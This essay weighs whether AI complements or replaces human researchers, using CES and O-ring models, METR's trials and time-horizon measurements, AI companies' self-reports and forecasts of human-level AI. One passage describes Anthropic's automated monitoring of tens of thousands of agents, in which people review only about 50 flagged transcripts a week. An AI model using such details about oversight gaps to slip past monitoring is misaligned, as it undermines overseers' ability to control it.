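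Unreported failures can reverse the apparent result of the Licklider test. Suppose that a model alone solves 2 per cent of the problems it tries, while a mathematician with the same model solves 20 per cent. A company runs the model on 5,000 problems and gets 100 proofs. Fifty mathematicians use the model on one problem each and get 10. The public sees ten machine-only proofs for every joint one, although adding a mathematician made success ten times as likely. The bias can also favour joint work, because mathematicians who spend a year with a chatbot and get nowhere are unlikely to announce it.

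Accounts of who did what are biased, because AI companies gain when their models appear to need no help and mathematicians gain when their guidance appears essential. Alpöge belongs to both groups, and he posted his proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He has denied a cynical reading of the timing, and he may be sincere in giving Claude so much credit, but readers could better judge who did what if they had the prompts.

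The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, argues that companies are attracted to mathematics because computers can check formal proofs automatically, The Next Web reported. A model can practise on such problems without waiting for a person to check its answers. So machines may become independent earliest in mathematics, and chemistry may not follow on the same schedule. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University who helped to write the declaration, argues in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that the publicity distorts the purpose of mathematics, which he takes to be human understanding. By that standard, several of the year's celebrated results were incomplete.

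Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle whether AI complements mathematicians or substitutes for them. The organisers would randomly assign each of a set of open problems either to a model alone or to a mathematician using the same model, with the same budget and deadline. They would check the answers in Lean and publish every failure.

Many attempts at a problem below the Millennium standard would be affordable. At the prices NPR used for OpenAI's run, a million tokens cost roughly $45 to $75. The run that improved the result on the zeta function's zeros used 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,400 to $2,400. Anthropic's costs may be quite different, but at anything like that price, a few hundred attempts would cost less than OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes in a week. The mathematicians' time would be scarcer than the money for these runs.

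## How the work left to people limits the pace of innovation

When attempts at a problem require few resources, mathematicians' time becomes the scarce input. Economists explain complementarity through this kind of scarcity. They treat innovation as a chain of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, and ask how much the whole chain speeds up when only the machines get faster. If people cannot speed up too, their tasks become a bottleneck that limits total output however fast the other tasks are.

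### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists usually write this as a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

*Y* = (*a*·*M*ʳ + (1 − *a*)·*H*ʳ)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is total output, here the pace of innovation. *M* is how much machines get done on their tasks, and *H* is how much people get done on theirs. The machines' tasks have weight *a*, between 0 and 1, and people's tasks have weight 1 − *a*. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The exponent *r* depends only on σ.

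When the elasticity is 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(*a*/*M* + (1 − *a*)/*H*). This describes a project in which machine work and human work happen one after the other. Suppose each takes 50 days, for a total of 100. If the machines become 100 times as fast, their part takes half a day and the project takes 50.5 days, so it goes 1.98 times as fast. Even infinitely fast machines would only double its speed. If the human work took only 10 of the 100 days, the same improvement would make the project 9.2 times as fast, and the limit would be 10. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

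With an elasticity of 2, extra machine work can make up for missing human work. If the weights are equal, raising *M* from 1 to 100 lifts output to (0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √1)², or about 30, and output has no upper limit as *M* grows. The table shows output when people's contribution stays at 1.

| Machines' contribution (*M*) | σ = 0.5, equal weights | σ = 0.5, human weight 0.1 | σ = 2, equal weights | Machines do every task |
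|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 30 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 2,550 | 10,000 |

Human work complements the machines in both equal-weight cases, since better machines make it more valuable. When *M* is 1, 10 per cent more human work adds about 0.05 to output. When *M* is 100, it adds 0.20 if σ is 0.5 and 0.27 if σ is 2. The 0.20 is a tenth of the project's output, but the 0.27 is less than a hundredth, so human work is the main limit on output only at the lower elasticity.

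### The last human task

The formula keeps the weights fixed, but machines also take over tasks that people used to do. People and machines are substitutes within a task that either can do, but they are complements across tasks because the project needs every task done.

Suppose ten people each do one of ten equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Machines take over the tasks one at a time and do each 100 times as well as a person. Output then depends on where the displaced people go.

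| Tasks that machines do | Output if displaced people leave | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 9.2 | 52.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

If displaced people leave, automating the first five tasks only doubles output, while automating the tenth and last multiplies it by almost 11. Just before that last step, output would rise by 85 per cent if the one remaining person worked twice as fast. Once a machine does her task, her speed no longer affects output. A person can therefore be the most valuable part of a process one year and add nothing the next, even though she is no worse at her job. Whether anyone would still pay her to do something else is a separate question of comparative advantage.

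Output rises much sooner when displaced people move to the remaining tasks. The last column optimistically assumes that ten people do ten times as much on one task as one person. Nine programmers who no longer need to write code may not help much in deciding which hypothesis to test.

Where an experiment is the slowest step, research could stay slow even if people had nothing left to add. Cells, for example, grow no faster in a laboratory without people. Slow progress is therefore not in itself evidence that people still add something to AI's work.

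### How much faster research could go

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this reasoning to research itself. In its model, researchers and machines share the tasks that produce new ideas, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. As machines accumulate, researchers become the scarce input. In the main case, a single burst of automation produces more ideas but does not change the long-run growth rate.

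Growth rises permanently if machines take over a fixed share of the remaining tasks every year, because the same number of researchers then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. In the chapter's simulation of the whole economy on this pattern, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even as their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. This is the closest result in the economics to Isaacson's "indefinitely", and it depends on there always being some task that machines cannot yet do.

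If machines take over every task in producing ideas, incomes in the model become infinite in a finite time, though something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of energy, would presumably prevent this. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the same can happen in the model while people still do some of the work. The last step of the published proof of that result was wrong. In his annotated copy, Charles Jones thanks the economist Phil Trammell for finding the mistake and supplying a correct proof, and links to another proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

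Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes calculations for individual fields of research. He uses an elasticity of 0.5, the median an earlier study he co-wrote found across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. A third of the budget goes to machines, buildings and materials, and laboratories can move money to whichever tasks are slow.

| What changes | Most that progress can speed up |
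|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
| The same, but for only half of those tasks, because telescopes and centrifuges do not improve | 1.44 times |
| Infinitely good machines also take over a quarter of people's tasks | 4 times |
| Infinitely good machines also take over 90 per cent of people's tasks | 225 times |

On these figures, how many tasks AI can do matters far more than how well it does them. A tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over about half of what human researchers now do, no matter how intelligent the machines are. Jones expects large differences between fields, because nearly all the work in pure mathematics is thinking, while much of the work in drug development and particle physics is experiment.

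He also gives an example from economics, his own field. Inverting the matrix behind one large statistical analysis by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones (2026) similarly writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people "must still decide what matrix to invert".

The elasticity of 0.5 is less certain than the arithmetic, because the earlier study estimated it by comparing research teams made up of different people, not by giving researchers better machines. The matrix example shows that a machine with one superhuman skill leaves the other tasks unchanged, but it provides little evidence about a machine that can also learn to choose the matrix.

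### Disagreement about weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an even lower elasticity, 0.3, for the whole economy. They call the slow tasks "weak links". Part of their evidence is that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s to about 3.0 per cent now, although computing power has grown enormously. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably spend a growing share of their money on it.

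At that elasticity, making software infinitely productive at everything it now does would raise total output by less than 1 per cent. Doing the same for half of all paid work, roughly the share that is cognitive, would raise output by just under a fifth.

The simulation results depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern, average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower scenario, the economy looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or 3 per cent of tasks stay human for ever. Decades of modest growth would therefore be no evidence that some tasks will always need people.

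*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two camps to how seriously economists take weak links. The disagreement is also about timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with nearly 10 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, because it expects machines to take over tasks much sooner. Someone can accept the formula and still think that the weight on human work will soon be close to zero.

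Two features of the model make it a weak guide to innovation in particular. The researchers asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a choice they describe as "heroic". They also assume that research is automated at the same pace as the rest of the economy. Since AI is much better at proving theorems than at rewiring a house, research could be automated much faster.

### Chains that one bad step can ruin

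The CES formula measures how much work gets done, but in some jobs the quality of the worst step determines whether the result is useful at all. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model represents this by multiplying the quality of all the steps together. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who is "mostly on the beat".

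Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands one task to a machine can spend more time on the others. For example, a researcher has six hours for three tasks, the quality of each task is the share of those hours she spends on it, and her output is the three qualities multiplied together. If she spends two hours on each, her output is 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33, or 0.037. If a machine takes over one task and does it at a quality of 0.3, slightly worse than she did, she has three hours for each of the others, and output about doubles to 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.075. A second machine of the same quality raises output to 0.09, because she can spend all six hours on the last task. Automating that task as well would cut output to 0.027.

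So a machine can be worth using for a task it does worse than the person. In this example, a machine is worth using for one task once its quality reaches 0.15 and for two once it reaches 0.25, but for all three only once it reaches 1, the best she can do with a full day. Gans and Goldfarb point out that comparing her with the machine one task at a time would give the wrong answer. They also find that automation may be worthwhile only if a firm automates several tasks together.

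*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models AI that can run several neighbouring steps in a row without handing the work back to a person. A firm may then give AI a step that a person does better, because passing the work to her and back costs more than her skill adds. In the first model, being better than AI at one step is enough to keep the researcher, but here it may not be. Productivity can jump when AI improves a little, for instance if the improvement joins two short runs of steps into a long one.

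### Choosing which tasks to automate

In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that people choose which tasks machines take over and are choosing badly. The title refers to Turing's test of whether a machine can imitate a person. He thinks researchers, companies and governments put too much effort into imitation and too little into machines that help people do new things. Workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power to the machines' owners. The trap is that without this power, they can no longer change the direction of the technology. Brynjolfsson partly blames the American tax system, which taxes wages more heavily than capital.

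He also argues that imitation has less to offer. A society that had automated every task known to the ancient Greeks would have plenty of pots and cloth, but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that AI can help workers without replacing them. They studied more than 5,000 customer support agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies. According to Legge (2025), the agents resolved 14 per cent more issues an hour, and the least skilled improved by 34 per cent. But this pattern suggests that the AI gave novices knowledge that experienced agents already had, and so helped them partly by substituting for experience.

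Economic history does not fit well with Brynjolfsson's argument. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later productivity growth. Most of the gain came from machines taking over more tasks rather than improving at the old ones. But workers could usually move to other tasks, which made their time more valuable. The trap Brynjolfsson describes becomes a serious danger when few such tasks remain. A company racing its rivals to develop a new drug would then have little reason to keep people in the process if they were its slowest part.

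### Timing software developers

Software is a good field for testing these models, because AI has taken over much of the coding while people have kept more of the planning and checking. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

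An AI tool that writes code in minutes can still slow a developer down if checking its work takes more time than the tool saves. Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand. The AI drafts a solution almost at once, but the developer spends six hours understanding and testing it, and half the time she has to discard it and do the task by hand. The task now takes an average of 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 hours. If checking took three hours and only one draft in ten failed, the average would be 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 hours.

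METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both margins of error include zero.

METR thinks these estimates are unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to join the study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours hard to count.

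By early 2026, METR was struggling to measure how people performed without AI, a comparison that most studies of augmentation depend on. Its trials also had no group in which AI worked alone.

### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Research sped up far less. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

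Kwa (2026), a METR researcher some of whose colleagues disagree with him, used the CES formula to connect the two kinds of figure. He started from Anthropic's earlier report that code per person had risen eightfold. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not sped up the rest of their work.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Total output per researcher |
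|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If coding and other work are strong complements, researchers must have moved most of their time to the other work, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If the two are substitutes, a smaller speed-up is enough. In every case, output rises to about 2.8 times its earlier level.

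Kwa notes that this agreement is a mathematical coincidence that holds only for numbers near 8. With an input of 45, his formulas give 3.7 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 12 times at an elasticity of 2. The first result would require coding to be about 550 times as fast per hour, which is hard to believe.

A likelier explanation is that lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, and people now ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write. Adjusting only for longer code lowers Kwa's estimate from about 2.8 to about 2, but his central guess is 2.5.

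Researchers also need computers to run their experiments, and coding faster does not give them more computers. Kwa cites an estimate that when researchers work 2.83 times as fast, AI progress is only 1.77 times as fast. That would fit Anthropic's statement that its research had not yet doubled in speed.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure in September, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no person involved. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It had not reached level 5 in any area, so people still had some part in all the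 work Anthropic measured.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists what it regards as people's remaining advantages: choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and knowing when an approach is a dead end. Some of Anthropic's own experiments suggest that these advantages are shrinking. In one, the task was to improve how well a weak AI model can train a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the performance gap between a strong model trained by a weak one and a strong model trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, for roughly $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

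In another test, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a project in an unhelpful direction, and asked AI models to suggest the next step instead. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The rise suggests that AI is improving even at the tasks that people have kept. The scores do not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general, because the test included only moments when a person had gone wrong, and another Claude model was the judge.

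Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. If the other 12 per cent had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as ever, the work would have gone only 1.14 times as fast, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. A company could therefore automate a good deal of its coding and gain little speed. But typing one sentence of guidance also counts as steering, so the 88 per cent does not measure how much time people spent.

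Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (The News International, November 2026). The gains may have come in the weeks between the report and the interview, or the two may have used different standards for what counts as a speed-up.

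All of these companies measured themselves. Anthropic sells coding tools, and its figure for code appeared in a document for prospective shareholders. Its models rated how much of the research they had led themselves, using internal records such as Slack messages. The company says it will let outside evaluators check its figures. Anthropic's and DeepMind's figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's 26 per cent includes work that people supervised, while DeepMind's remaining 12 per cent excludes work that people steered.

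### Whole projects without people

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents, working without people, complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). Other researchers designed the test, but this second result comes from the company that made the model.

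The O-ring model helps interpret such a score. Suppose every project has ten steps, AI must get all ten right, and mistakes at different steps are unrelated. In the table, a person can also find and repair one bad step in each project.

| AI's success at each step | AI alone completes | AI with the person completes | Person's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 2.5% | 14% | 11 points |
| 92% | 41% | 79% | 38 points |
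| 99% | 90% | 99.6% | 9 points |

In this example, the person strongly complements AI at its 2026 level but added much less a year earlier. Her contribution peaks when AI alone completes roughly a third of projects, then falls. Real projects do not have ten equal steps, and mistakes tend to cluster, so the peak could be elsewhere. But a person who repairs mistakes contributes most when the AI makes a few, rather than many or none.

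Freelance projects also come from clients who have already decided what they want. An AI that completed all of them would show that it can carry out a commission, but not that it can work out what to make, which inventors often have to do.

### Checking as the bottleneck

The person in that example also has to find the bad step, which is often the slow part. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao says that people can now generate thousands of theories for a scientific problem, and "Now we have to verify them, evaluate them". He says AI has made his papers richer, with more code, pictures and references to earlier work. But he still does the core mathematics with pen and paper, and AI would not have made a paper without those additions much faster to write.

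Anthropic's staff used to spend their time writing code, but human review of code has become the bottleneck there, The Decoder reports. In security, Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the world's important software within weeks, and fixing them became the slow step.

Companies are responding by automating the checks. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. The company also monitors its agents, about 30,000 of which were at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that one automated system examined every action before it took effect, and another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People saw about 50 of those. This monitoring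 is meant to detect dangerous behaviour, not to assess whether research is correct, but it shows how little of the work people can look at.

Automatic checking works best when a computer can recognise a right answer, as Lean can for mathematical proofs. Software tests can do this in part. Nobody has a similar way to check whether a research direction is worth a year of work. Using a second AI model as the judge may not help much, because it tends to make the same kinds of mistakes as the first.

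Margondai and colleagues conclude that people should move towards specifying, checking and overseeing work, and note that labour-market data have barely begun to show this shift. A company can also remove a checking bottleneck by checking less. That may be sensible for a prototype, where a missed mistake wastes an afternoon, but reckless for a drug, where it can kill people. Human checking will therefore probably last longest where mistakes are serious and slow to be noticed.

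## Forecasts of human-level AI from progress in neural networks

How long people keep the checking, and the other work that machines cannot yet do well, depends on how fast AI improves. In 2014 Isaacson reported a hope that thinking machines would arrive within 20 years, or by 2034. By December 2026 some forecasters expected them around 2027, and others around 2050.

### The early record

In 1950, as Isaacson recounts, Turing predicted that within fifty years a machine with about a billion binary digits of memory would be able to fool a questioner for five minutes 30 per cent of the time. He was accurate about the hardware, since an ordinary home computer had roughly that much memory in 2000, but no program of the time could hold the conversation. Language models passed Turing's 30 per cent mark more than twenty years late. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen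 reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute tests when it was told to play a character.

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the Perceptron, an early neural network, which learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Newspapers reported that such machines would be "capable of what amounts to original thought". Nobody could measure how much progress separated sorting cards from thinking, so the forecast was a guess about what the method could eventually do.

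Isaacson complained that enthusiasts had kept making such guesses ever since, and that true AI was "always about 20 years away". Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found some evidence for this in 2012, when they collected 95 predictions dating back to 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Twenty years is soon enough for a forecast to seem relevant, but the forecaster will probably have retired by the time anyone checks it.

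The record of failed forecasts is a good reason to distrust a date given without a method, but it is weak evidence that AI is far off, because the same forecasts would have failed whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2130. Isaacson also listed things that a four-year-old could do and computers could not: Google could not say whether a crocodile can play basketball, and a robot had trouble picking up a crayon. The list described the technology of 2014 accurately but was of little use as a forecast, since any chatbot can now answer the crocodile question, though robots are still clumsy.

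### Computing power and the brain

Later forecasters tried to improve on earlier predictions by using measurements. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina's work with that of programs that detect edges and movement, then scaled up to the whole brain. He estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of ten trillion calculations a second. He then extended the trend in the price of computing and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

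In 1999 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations a second. This is 2,000 times Moravec's figure, but if computing power per dollar doubles every year, the difference delays the date by only 11 years. Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

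Both men were right that computers would become fast enough. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in the early 2000s, and a graphics card costing about $1,000 passed it around 2020, ten years ahead of his schedule. None of these machines could think like a person when it reached that speed, because a fast computer still needs a program capable of human thought. Neural networks have to be trained first, which takes far more computation than answering one question.

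In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a model that could transform the economy. Her estimates, based on biology, ranged from the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, to the computation done by all nervous systems over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She put several estimates in between, gave each a weight, and projected how algorithms, chip prices and spending would change.

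The anchors differ by 17 powers of ten. If the computation that companies can afford grows tenfold every two years, that is a difference of 34 years, so the forecast depends mostly on the weight given to each anchor. Cotra's median was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because AI was progressing faster than she had expected. The lowest anchor has since proved too low. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as much computation to train as Cotra's estimate for a human childhood, according to the research group Epoch AI, and it did not transform the economy.

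### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR uses a more direct measure, based on giving software tasks to skilled people and AI agents. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is the time the task takes a person, not the time the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

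To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the results. It has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore two hours.

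A model that succeeds half the time can also be consistent on many individual tasks. On tasks close to the length of GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person working with it would be useful if they could recognise the tasks it always fails, but would otherwise waste time redoing correct work.

METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On that trend, AI would complete half of all month-long software tasks (167 working hours) in 2030. Progress has been faster since 2024. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for that period after enlarging its set of tasks in January, down from 109 days with the earlier set. In May an early version of Claude Mythos reached a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80 per cent success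 rate, though METR warned that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

The individual figures are rough. In a list of the method's limits published by METR (2026), one of its researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. Its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, a gap of about three and a half doublings, or 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

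METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested.

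Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have required little improvement in AI.

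The largest uncertainty is whether the doubling time will change. The table starts from the May 2026 figure of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent success and assumes that the next doubling takes four months.

| Each later doubling takes | Horizon reaches one working year | Horizon reaches three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent less time than the one before | June 2028 | August 2028 |
| The same time | June 2029 | January 2030 |
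| 10 per cent more time than the one before | February 2031 | June 2032 |

Tripling the target moves the date by two to sixteen months, while small changes in pace move it by about three to four years. In the top row, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. An infinite horizon can make sense, because an AI that could do anything a person can do would have no longest task. METR's researcher accepts this argument and expects growth to speed up at some point, but there is little data on when. He noted that one such assumption in a well-known forecasting model could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

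Even a correct horizon applies only to the kind of task METR tests, namely self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The same method gives similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Tasks inside AI companies

People who already know a project do a task much faster than newcomers, so benchmarks that time newcomers overstate what AI can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what AI does inside the companies that build it. At 80 per cent success, agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The extrapolations would have predicted tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that the gap grew between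 June and October 2026.

There is a gap in level, but the gap in growth depends on which success rate one chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that between March and October the share of the company's research tasks that agents could complete alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

These figures imply that the length of task agents can complete at given odds of success doubled every three to five months, which is about METR's pace. The odds (successes divided by failures) on the shorter tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.85, or 2.85 times, in seven months. Doubling the length of the task cut the odds by a factor of 2.0 in March and 1.6 in October, so the improvement was equal to between one and a half and two and a third doublings of task length. The calculation is rough, since the mix of tasks may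 have changed, but it suggests that agents are improving quickly at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones, perhaps because the instructions were unclear.

Agents' success rates also varied widely with the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI still describes people as a core part of its research.

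Work that needs judgement is harder to measure and, so far, harder for AI. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. The trend on checkable tasks continued. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

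### A scenario and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, forecasts AI progress as a month-by-month story. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best AI researchers by that autumn, and superintelligence follows at the end of the year. Readers can check a scenario this detailed against events at dozens of points, which they can't do with a forecast that gives only a date. But each added detail makes the story less likely to come true, even though it also makes it more vivid.

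In August 2026 the writers compared the scenario with events and judged that the world was moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Their forecasts had moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

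The biggest revision came in November, after METR reported on the 11 weeks that four of its researchers had spent at Anthropic. They found that the company's models had been gaining points on a capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the change to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. This estimate deserves little weight because the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

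Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used this to forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the speed from 1 to about 1.7. The forecast uses several methods and assumes that nobody deliberately slows down.

| Method | Date |
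|---|---|
| Extending the trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match a speed of 1.7 | February 2027 |

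The dates agree more closely than the methods justify. Most of them rely on Anthropic's measurements or statements by its staff, so an error there would shift several dates together. The forecast in the last row has a different problem. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive of the group's versions of the model, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026. Keeping only the simulations that match means discarding at least 24 of every 25, and the forecasters say they could not establish why the model was wrong. Its failure to predict current progress makes it a weak guide to next year, though it erred by predicting progress that was too slow.

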